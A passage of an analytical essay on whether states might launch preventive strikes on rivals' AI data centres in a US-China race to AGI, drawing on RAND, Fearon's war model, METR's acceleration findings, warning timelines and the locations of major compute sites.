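According to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language posting of a RAND summary, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and date are unclear. In 1981, Israeli leaders knew roughly when the Osirak reactor would start. Leaders worried about AGI may have nothing as definite.

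### When a preventive attack is most likely

The most systematic study of the question is by Burdette and Demelash of RAND. They argue that a preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power to leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and believes that force is a cost-effective way to stop the shift. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, quotes the four variables they use:

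- the characteristics of the expected shift in power;
- how effective the available kinds of preventive attack would be;
- how much each would cost;
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the chance that it will make extreme demands once it is stronger.

The first three correspond roughly to parts of Fearon's power-shift condition. The fourth helps explain why states tolerate some rising powers and attack others. Begin was sure that Saddam Hussein would use a bomb or threaten to, so he saw little to lose by starting the conflict sooner. A government that expected to live reasonably well under a stronger rival would have much less reason to take that risk.

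Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first state to develop it. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states that are behind can expect to catch up. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought that AGI would permanently leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and that they could use force without causing a general war. Leaders would find the second hard to believe if the enemy had nuclear weapons.

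Clark concludes that the risk depends heavily on how strongly national leaders believe in AGI. Advisers who tell politicians that the technology could change the world may help them prepare, but may also persuade them that they cannot let a rival have it.

The study analyses three scenarios for preventive attack. The abstract of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a version of the same paper, gives two main findings: war is unlikely in absolute terms, and a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

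The first finding fits the framework, in which a government strikes preventively only if it believes that power will shift against it, a strike would work, the consequences would be tolerable and the rival will be hostile. It also fits the historical record, since states have often feared a rival's rise but seldom gone to war to stop it.

There are good reasons to expect the second finding too. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly is acting on a forecast. The state with AGI may also have better weapons and intelligence, which would let it attack more effectively and suffer less in return. It can also see that its advantage will end as the rival catches up.

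Fearon's 1995 model shows how much the attacker's current strength matters. Suppose again that next year counts for 0.9 of this year, so that everything in dispute is worth 10. A state that is behind has a 60 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 20 percent chance next year, when its rival will have AGI. It does better to fight than to accept the best peaceful offer only if the war would cause it less than 5 in damage. A state with a monopoly on AGI has a 90 percent chance of winning this year and a 50 percent chance once its rival catches up. It does better to fight if the damage would be less than 8. Both states expect their chance of winning to fall by 40 percentage points, but the stronger one would accept much more damage to prevent that.

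These numbers are invented, and a nuclear war could easily do more than 8 worth of damage. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the monopolist's chance of winning would also be far below 90 percent. The danger is greatest if a state with AGI wrongly believes it can disarm its rival, or thinks it can bomb a few data centres without starting a war.

This finding reverses the usual lesson of June 1967, when a state that considered itself vulnerable attacked an enemy it feared. Here the stronger state would attack while it was still ahead. If the United States had AGI and China did not, Chinese training facilities could be in more danger than American ones, even though the United States would have far more depth in AI. A policy that only tried to reassure the weaker side would therefore not address the more likely attacker.

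Israel's later record fits the finding much better. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but outside experts generally believe that it had them well before 1981. Its attacks on Osirak and al-Kibar, and its campaigns against Iran, were attempts by the only nuclear-armed state in the region to remain the only one. The United States had a similar motive when it considered bombing China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s, although a few other states already had nuclear weapons by then and it was trying to keep the number small. Israel's record therefore gives some support to the idea that a state with a monopoly may use force to keep it, but this support comes from the raids in which Israel's narrow borders mattered least.

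### What China might do instead, and what a strike would cost

Mueller points out that Chinese leaders may not think they have to reach AGI first, though the argument that China would attack American facilities assumes they do. They could let American companies do the expensive and uncertain work of getting there, copy the results, and expect to be better at using them. A "fast follower" would want to spy on American laboratories and would gain little from bombing them. Chinese leaders may also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that a private company had built.

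This strategy becomes less attractive as the leader's advantage grows. According to 华侨网, the CNAS report cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the United States is months ahead of China in advanced models, while China could make sudden breakthroughs in robotics. In the last chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the gaps between the major powers to be too short for the leader to remake the international order. A state can follow quite comfortably at that distance. If automated research made the lead grow by itself, following would stop working, and Chinese leaders might find this out too late to change course.

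The United States would find it harder to be the follower. Stokes acknowledges, 华侨网 reports, that for decades the US government has not organised its intelligence agencies to steal technology. If it lost the lead, the United States might therefore have fewer options short of force, which is one reason to take the CNAS debate seriously.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, responded to that debate on 4 September 2026 by writing that China should treat an American attack on its data centres as a declaration of war. He thinks China should first hit American bases and American-owned data centres in the Asia-Pacific region. He thinks it should also strike targets in the United States, and notes that an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead costs only a few hundred million yuan. He wants China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready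 for use as soon as possible, a number the Pentagon expects it to pass by 2030.

Hu described himself as a retired journalist giving a private opinion and said that officials on neither side would discuss such a scenario in public, so his article does not show what Beijing would do. He thinks the United States might attack if it believed that it could destroy the data centres and that China would not strike back. He says he wants China to deter the attack by convincing the United States that it would strike back, so that the war never happens.

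Like his critic William Hartung, Stokes accepts that strikes could lead to full-scale war between the two countries, according to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the dispute. The two governments were then preparing for their first formal talks on AI safety, planned for the middle of that month.

Israel never had to reckon with retaliation on this scale. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981 and did not hit back, and neither did Syria in 2007. Iran retaliated in 2025, but each time Israel could be fairly confident that the state it attacked was unable to destroy it, and an American or Chinese leader could not. The Israeli record therefore helps explain when a state wants to strike preventively, but it is a much weaker guide to whether a state would dare to strike a nuclear power.

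But nuclear weapons do not deter every kind of attack. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to destroy nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. Mueller accepts that there must be some level of violence below which a state could attack AI facilities with little risk of nuclear retaliation, though nobody can be sure in advance where it lies. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a country's survival much better than its data centres. They weaken the motive for a strike, because the state that is behind can expect to survive, but a government that still has the motive may think it can get away with a small attack.

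### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the ways of preventing such an attack into three approaches, each of which works on a different part of the attacker's decision.

The first, "protect and preempt", is meant to convince the attacker that a strike would fail. A state can shoot down incoming missiles, hide its facilities, strengthen them, or keep enough spare capacity that losing one site matters little. These measures work whether or not the rival believes any threat or promise. But the state has to pay for most of them in advance, and it may gain little if it leaves some weak points exposed, because the rival can choose where to attack. They also discourage a rival only if attacking has some downside. A missile strike always does, but a hacker can try repeatedly for very little money. The "preempt" part involves destroying the rival's means of attack before it can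 use them, which could start the war the policy was supposed to prevent.

"Threaten and respond" relies on punishment. Mueller thinks that threatening to destroy the attacker's own AI facilities in return would not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly lose its own programme to destroy its rival's. The threat has to be of something worse, such as Hu's proposal to hit American soil, and the attacker has to believe it. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe if it answers a massive bombardment than a limited strike, and hardest to believe if it answers sabotage that the victim cannot trace. Announcing exact limits makes a threat more credible but shows the rival how far it can safely go, a problem that Israel also faced with its triggers for war.

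The third approach, "reassure and reward", makes not attacking more attractive. The leading state could share some technology, let outsiders see more of its work, or deliberately leave its facilities vulnerable, as MAIM proposes. Mueller compares a China that expected to lose the race decisively with Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought the alternative was worse. Reassurance would directly address that kind of desperation. However, reputations change slowly, foreign governments believe actions more than words, and a state can go back on a promise of restraint as easily as on a threat.

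A government can combine these approaches, but some measures conflict. Most clearly, a state cannot both protect its data centres to deter an attack and leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Mueller generally favours protection, because most defensive measures do not help a state attack anyone. He also recommends investing in tracing covert attacks, talking to China about shared risks, and ending exaggeration of AGI's military power. The US government has limited influence over such exaggeration, because AI companies have a financial interest in making AGI sound as powerful as possible.

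### Riding out a rival's AGI

Mueller and his RAND colleague David Frelinger later turned the emphasis on protection into a national strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare to survive the arrival of AGI, however it unfolds. The name recalls nuclear planning, where a force that can "ride out" an attack does not have to fire at the first warning. This was one of the main sources of stability in the Cold War, because a government confident that its submarines would survive an attack could wait and check whether an alarm was false.

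Under AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. It would also develop defences against new weapons that a rival's AI might make possible, so that it would have less to fear if China got ahead. Resilient facilities give a state more target's depth, and the new defences give it more attacker's depth.

Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race is dangerous mainly because people expect the first state to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believed it could cope with coming second would feel less pressure to cut corners or attack. Frelinger and Mueller do not present this as a way to win the race or slow it down.

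Other researchers favour similar policies. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay replying to MAIM, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. A July paper, RAND (2026), adds an economic argument for resilience. If advanced AI leads to frequent accidents and misuse, its value to a country will depend on how far its benefits exceed the damage. A state that reached AGI second but handled such incidents well might be better off than the winner, which would make the race less important.

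One problem with resilience is that a rival may interpret new defences as preparation for an attack, which is why exposed facilities are preferable under MAIM. Another is that the US government would have to start building defences before it knew what weapons AGI would produce.

AGI Rideout and MAIM therefore lead to different predictions about what happens when a state protects its compute. Neither proposal works through every case, but their reasoning implies the following:

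| What the state does with its compute | Prediction from MAIM | Prediction from AGI Rideout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps it in a few exposed sites | Fairly stable, because rivals can stop any bid for dominance | Dangerous, because one successful strike could achieve a lot |
| Spreads it over many sites | Less stable, because rivals lose their hold over the project | Safer, because each strike achieves less |
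| Moves it into one buried site | Most dangerous during construction, when rivals can still act | Somewhat safer once finished, though rivals would know exactly what to attack |

Burdette and Demelash, whom Clark quotes, favor resilience, recommending "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" if AGI turns out to depend on very large amounts of compute. Mueller points out a practical weakness in MAIM. The American AI sector is already large and spread across several private companies, so making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult both physically and politically. The effect of a strike also depends on how quickly the victim could replace what it lost.

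The record of strikes on nuclear programmes gives each side some support. Iran kept its Fordow plant secret for as long as it could. No one attacked it during construction, and it operated for more than a decade before the United States bombed it in 2025. Fordow and the sites Iraq hid after Osirak suggest that protection can postpone an attack for a long time. But at Osirak, the approaching deadline led Israel to attack sooner, as MAIM's supporters would expect.

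How quickly a country protects its facilities may therefore matter as much as how it protects them. A crash programme to move all frontier training underground would give a rival an obvious deadline for a strike, whereas gradual dispersal would not. Mueller expects American companies to resist giving up efficiency for resilience unless the government can convince them that they need to, so the change would probably be slow in the United States.

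## How much warning a state would have

Premise 3 is that a state behind in AI would have little warning of its rival's success. Let W be the warning time, from when the state sees the threat until it is too late to act against it. Let S be the time a government needs to prepare a strike, and R the time it needs to respond in some other way, such as catching up or protecting its nuclear forces. A strike looks like the only answer when W is longer than S but shorter than R.

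At al-Kibar, S was about half a year, from the photographs of spring 2007 to the raid that September. R is harder to estimate for AI. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. A year's warning would therefore be plenty for a government that expected to catch up at the usual speed, but far too little for one that expected the gap to keep growing or needed to build new submarines.

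### Warning of an attack and warning of a lead

A state has between a few minutes and a few weeks of warning before an attack, and the evidence is mostly physical. In 1967, for example, Israel could count the Egyptian divisions as they arrived in Sinai. A state can have months or years of warning that a rival is gaining a lead in AI, but some of the evidence can be seen only inside the rival's buildings.

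Waiting was hard for Israel in 1967 because the call-up was draining its economy and Egypt could attack at any moment. A government watching its rival build a data centre has neither problem. It can use the time for spying, talks, defences and its own AI programme, and still strike next month if things get worse. It could therefore face the pressure Israel faced in June 1967 only near the end of the rival's AI project, and only if the last stage was short and the government knew that stage had begun.

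### What outsiders can see at each stage

An AI project first becomes visible when the developer orders chips. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage points out that a handful of companies supply most advanced chips. Nvidia designs them and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, relying on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Large buyers usually commit about a year ahead, and listed companies report their spending every quarter.

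It is harder to find out who will use the chips, because one country's companies can run a data centre in another. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers were flying abroad with suitcases of hard drives to get round American chip controls. To bomb a training run like that, a government would have to attack a third country.

Construction is the easiest stage to watch. A large campus takes roughly one to two years to build, and commercial satellites can photograph it every few days. But in 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved into an empty factory in Memphis and had 100,000 chips running after 122 days.

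A grid connection for a site of this size often takes several years in the United States, so many developers install their own gas turbines instead. Turbines are easy to spot because they are hot. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial thermal images showing 33 turbines running at xAI's Memphis site, although the city's mayor had said only 15 were on.

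Power data show how much computing a site is doing, but not what the computing is for. A long training run uses a fairly steady amount of power, while a site that serves customers usually uses more by day. But this difference is fading, because in the later stages of training the chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do for customers.

Those later stages are the hardest to see from outside. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, the newer model is K3 with further training, yet it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an independent index. An improvement of this kind, like a better algorithm, requires no new building.

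A finished model can then stay inside the company for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models in 2026 could argue that its rate of progress had barely changed. The speed-up is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

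Spies could fill some of these gaps. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers, and hackers reportedly got into OpenAI in 2023. The Chinese government may therefore know much more about American models than the American public does.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that a standoff based on threats of sabotage, such as MAIM, is stable only while each side can see the other's projects clearly. They think visibility is probably high now, because frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change. They also list as open research questions how long a country would need to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability. A government would need those answers to estimate W well.

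### The gap between American and Chinese models

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. By Epoch AI's count, the gap has stayed between four and 14 months since 2023. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was roughly as capable overall as an American model from six months earlier, and roughly as good at hacking as one from four months earlier. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the gap at up to nine months.

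Scores are less consistent. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October, the smallest on record. Two months later, the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?", 2026) found no Chinese model in the top ten of the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro came twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

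Much of that change came from a revision of the test. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added harder software and research tasks and more unpublished questions to its index. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. Qi thinks the new version is fairer because it measures long, difficult work. The earlier Kimi K3 also trailed in hacking, scoring 32.2 percent on government tests, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

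All these figures compare released models, so the real American lead is longer if American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do.

The leading state gets better warning in one respect. It has already been through each stage, so it knows what its rival will soon be able to do, while a state that is behind has to recognise something it has never built. This is another reason to take seriously Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. But the United States would have more projects to watch than China would. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. DeepSeek was barely known before early 2025, when its success wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks.

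### Why the last stage may be short

Until recently, the argument that AI would speed up its own development was mostly theoretical. In August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. It noted that some economic models predicted years of progress in a few months, and that people still disagreed a lot about the evidence.

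The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speedup. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

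The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. Investigators with this much access still produced a wide range, so a foreign intelligence service would probably do worse.

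Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply for the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each used to contribute half and only the methods have sped up, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra's range is two to three times.
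2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need chips. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, the work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the figure today might be about ten.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra writes that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

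A speed-up like this could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and moves at twice the old pace for a year, while China keeps to the old pace. The United States makes 24 months of progress and China makes 12, so the lead grows to 19 months. At the bottom of METR's range it would grow to only about eight months, and at the top to about 30. This assumes that the whole United States moves at one company's pace and that Chinese developers get no speed-up of their own. But a Chinese government that believed the higher figures could no longer count on catching up, so R would become much longer than any warning it was likely to get.

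### The case for gradual progress

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. A rival could plan around this trend, but it may have steepened. Epoch AI also reports that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have lagged the best closed ones by four months, or eight points. Eight points in four months is a rate of roughly 24 points a year.

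The speed-up may also be narrow. Most of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Strategy, diplomacy and running a weapons programme are hard to check.

Bottlenecks could also slow AI progress. METR's Thomas Kwa argued before the assessment that other parts of research limit the gains from faster coding, though some of his colleagues disagree. If half of a researcher's time goes on work that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding would only double the pace. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the detailed analysis, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

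On this evidence, AI research has sped up by an uncertain amount, and nobody has yet seen a sudden jump. Fearon argues that military power should also change more slowly than the models, because factories still have to build the weapons. For now, a lagging state could expect to see its position worsen over many months, which leaves time to talk and to start protecting its nuclear forces. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, so the lagging state might be less and less sure how fast its position was worsening.

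### When a strike would be too early or too late

The timeline below describes an imaginary two-year project that starts with an empty field. Each stage takes about as long as recent projects suggest it would.

| Months | What the developer does | What a rival could see | Could a strike still matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–3 | Orders chips, buys land | Purchases and permits | Hardly, since the developer could build elsewhere |
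| 4–11 | Builds halls, power and cooling | Nearly everything, by satellite | Yes, it would delay the project |
| 12–14 | Installs the chips | Deliveries, heat, test loads | Yes, it would destroy the most expensive equipment |
| 15–18 | Runs the main training | A heavy, steady power load | Yes, it could interrupt the run |
| 19–20 | Improves the model with further training | Very little without spies | Perhaps, if no copy has left the site |
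| 21–23 | Uses the model for its own research | Very little without spies | Only to slow that research |
| 24 | Releases the model | What the model can do | Too late to stop the model |

A strike would do the most damage between about months 12 and 18. At that point the attacker's only public evidence would be a large building full of chips, similar to many that serve ordinary customers. Good evidence that the model was dangerous would appear only from about month 19, when the developer may already have copied the weights. Cautious governments would therefore tend to wait until a strike was useless, and any government frightened enough to strike earlier would be guessing that the model was dangerous.

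Israel's deadline for striking Osirak was the start-up of the reactor. The equivalent deadline in an AI project is the moment an engineer copies a file, which nobody outside the company would notice.

The timeline also overstates how much warning the rival would have. A developer that already owns a large site can skip the first 14 months and start the next model on the chips it has. The warning then lasts only as long as the training run, and there is none if the improvement comes from further training of an existing model. If AI doubled the pace of research, two months of internal use would achieve what used to take four.

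### Whether ambiguity or speed is the danger

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about which part of this timeline is most dangerous.

Kreps sees the danger in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how capable their rivals are, what they intend or what would provoke them. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that fast development would be safer than slow, provided that the main governments could follow it through published tests, compute tracking and energy use. Once AGI existed, rivals could use it to simulate a crisis and see how the other side might react, which would make misunderstanding less likely.

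Brundage thinks the speed of change is itself the problem. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, which would leave a frightened government no time for the diplomacy and hard thinking about deterrence that made the Cold War fairly stable. That work took years, and the superpowers set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to war.

In 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then fits Brundage's forecast much better.

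Kreps's remedy also depends on speed and openness going together, but a faster race may be more secretive. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival does not could lose out. Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies face the same risk, because evidence that would show outsiders how fast research is moving would also help a competitor.

Still, Kreps is right that ambiguity can cause a war without any sudden breakthrough, and a period of ambiguity could easily be followed by a breakthrough. Governments might spend years reacting to unclear signals, then have only a few months to react to the breakthrough itself.

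### Israel's triggers and AI red lines

Israel's triggers for war, such as the closure of the Straits of Tiran, were events that everybody could see, but most proposed red lines for AI could be crossed out of public view. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A government could not tell from outside whether a system had crossed that line. Limits on the compute used for training, which the draft treaty on superintelligence would impose, are easier to check but are a less reliable guide to danger, since better methods can produce more capable systems with the same chips.

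Anthropic's safety policy sets a red line of its own, a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

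METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review almost four months after that date. If a company and the inspectors it invited can disagree for that long about whether a threshold has been crossed, a hostile government could miss a crossing or believe one had happened when it had not.

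Israel's false alarms arose differently, because it could usually see what its enemies were doing but not what they intended. In February 1960 Nasser moved much of his army into Sinai after a false Soviet report that Israel was about to attack Syria. Israel quietly sent troops south, no war followed, and Nasser withdrew after some weeks. When Egyptian troops moved into Sinai again in May 1967, Israeli analysts at first expected the same outcome.

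With AI, a government can misjudge a rival's capabilities as well as its intentions. Z.ai rated the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI, however, measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that GLM-5.2 could not have seen in training. An analyst who relied on Z.ai's figures would have thought China was closer to matching American models than it was.

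Intentions are just as easy to misread. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout industry, health care and government, and are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, a huge new Chinese data centre is weak evidence of a bid for dominance, though American officials might see it as such a bid.

In 1960 Israel could respond to an ambiguous move by sending troops south and bring them home when the danger passed, but a strike on a data centre cannot be undone. The smaller steps Brundage recommends include advance notice of major model releases and mutual visits to research sites, which would give a worried government some way to check its fears before acting.

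## How compute differs from territory, and what a strike on it would achieve

Premise 4 is that a strike on a rival's training facilities would remove the threat. A government can wreck a data centre, as Iran showed in March 2026. But an AI programme can usually start again, so the value of a strike depends on how long it would delay the programme and whether the attacker would be safer in the meantime.

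### The weapons that survive a strike

On 5 June 1967 the Israeli air force destroyed the aircraft that would have bombed Israel. Military planners call this counterforce, meaning an attack on the enemy's weapons rather than its cities or industry. Each Egyptian bomber destroyed on the ground made Israel safer immediately, regardless of how Egypt wanted to respond.

Bombing a data centre leaves the rival's armed forces intact. If China destroyed every training site in the United States, American missiles, bombers and submarines would all still work, and the American government would have a strong reason to use some of them. China would probably be in more danger after the strike than before it.

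The biggest difference between the two cases is how a strike affects the attacker's chance of winning an immediate war. In Fearon's model, attacking airfields raises that chance, so the first-strike advantage (p1 − p2) is large. Attacking data centres leaves it roughly unchanged, so the advantage is close to zero, and the attacker can only hope to lower q2, the rival's chance of winning a later war.

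Armed forces now use commercial data centres, which creates a partial exception. Kahn notes that the Pentagon's shared cloud programme runs on the same infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. According to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, a targeting system that included Anthropic's Claude helped select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. If an army could no longer aim or coordinate without such systems, bombing the data centres behind them would be partly counterforce. But nuclear missiles do not need a data centre to launch, and an army can keep spare copies of its models in bunkers at home, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

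### Losing land and losing chips

A country may not survive the loss of its main cities and farmland, but a data centre is expensive equipment, and its owner can order more. Unlike land, the chips would have lost much of their value within a few years anyway, as newer ones made them out of date. In September 2024 the largest AI site in the world had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. The largest site today has the power of more than 1.1 million, so the 2024 leader would now have less than a tenth of the largest site's computing power.

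Copies of a model's weights in other cities or countries would also survive a strike, but every extra copy gives spies another chance to steal the model. A developer that worries mainly about theft may keep the weights in very few places, which would make it easier for a strike to destroy them all.

The researchers would normally survive a strike too, and would know how to train the model again. The second attempt should be cheaper, since they would know which methods had failed. An attacker could try to kill them, as Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. But thousands of people at several companies know how to build frontier models, and killing them would look much more like the start of a war than damaging a cooling plant.

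An AI company that loses its chips can rent others, whereas a country cannot rent replacements for lost territory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it. If bombs destroyed a leading developer's main site, the American government could ask other owners to make room. Lennart Heim, an analyst of AI chips, says in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that companies don't need chips on their own premises, because they can build in Malaysia, for example, and use the chips remotely.

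American companies also put some of their compute in friendly countries. Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE, a site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, would open this month with the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s and have two million by 2028. An attacker would have to bomb several countries to destroy all the chips. But spreading them out could also make some of the sites more tempting targets, because bombing an American ally is less dangerous than bombing the United States. Such sites are among the first targets in Hu Xijin's proposal for Chinese retaliation.

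Data centres also serve civilians, unlike the airfields Israel bombed in 1967. Under the laws of war, an attacker may hit a civilian building only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A site used to train a commercial model and run it for customers would often not be a lawful target.

Civilian use also gives the developer compute that it can move to research after a strike. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving around a billion users. A company like that could lose half its chips, stop serving customers and carry on with research at full strength. It would give up most of its revenue to do so, much as Russia gave up land in 1812 to keep its army. In this sense compute provides strategic depth, at least for a company whose government is willing to fund it.

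### Where the chips are

Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI data centres worldwide, whose chips can together draw 15.1 gigawatts. Most are in the United States. Texas has 14, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. The table lists the five sites with the most compute and two large Chinese sites.

| Site | Location | Main users | Compute (thousands of H100 equivalents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
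| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Anthropic | 1,112 |
| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019 |
| New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Atlanta area, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769 |
| Pryor (North) | Pryor, Oklahoma | Google DeepMind | 637 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Hebei province, China | Alibaba | about 130 (January 2026) |
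| Huawei Horinger | Inner Mongolia, China | Not known; Huawei owns the chips | 81 |

The Chinese sites are much smaller. Horinger has 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute, even though Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that it cost $6.4 billion and that construction began in 2023. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. China's share is also harder to find. Smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and the middle estimate is about a third of all the AI compute China had. Intelligence agencies may know where some of those chips are, but probably not all of them.

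An attacker can easily see the big American sites, but there are a lot of them. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracked 86 sites, which held about 44 percent of the world's AI compute. The United States has 72 percent of the world's compute, so even if all 86 sites were American, they would hold only about 60 percent of the country's total. An attacker who wanted to destroy half of American compute would therefore have to hit most of these sites, across a continent.

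A single company's compute is more concentrated. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Its total has grown a lot since, but Abilene alone may still provide about a fifth of it. The growth of the largest sites may also be starting to help an attacker. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, faster than the world's total compute. If that continues, the biggest sites will hold a growing share of all chips.

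Territory still protects compute through distance. Texas and Nebraska are thousands of kilometres from China. To reach them, China would need submarines close to the American coast, drones hidden inside the United States, or long-range conventional missiles, which American radar operators could not tell from nuclear ones. American bombers could reach Inner Mongolia, as they reached Fordow in 2025, but Chinese air defences are far stronger than Iran's were.

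### Power, cooling and chip factories

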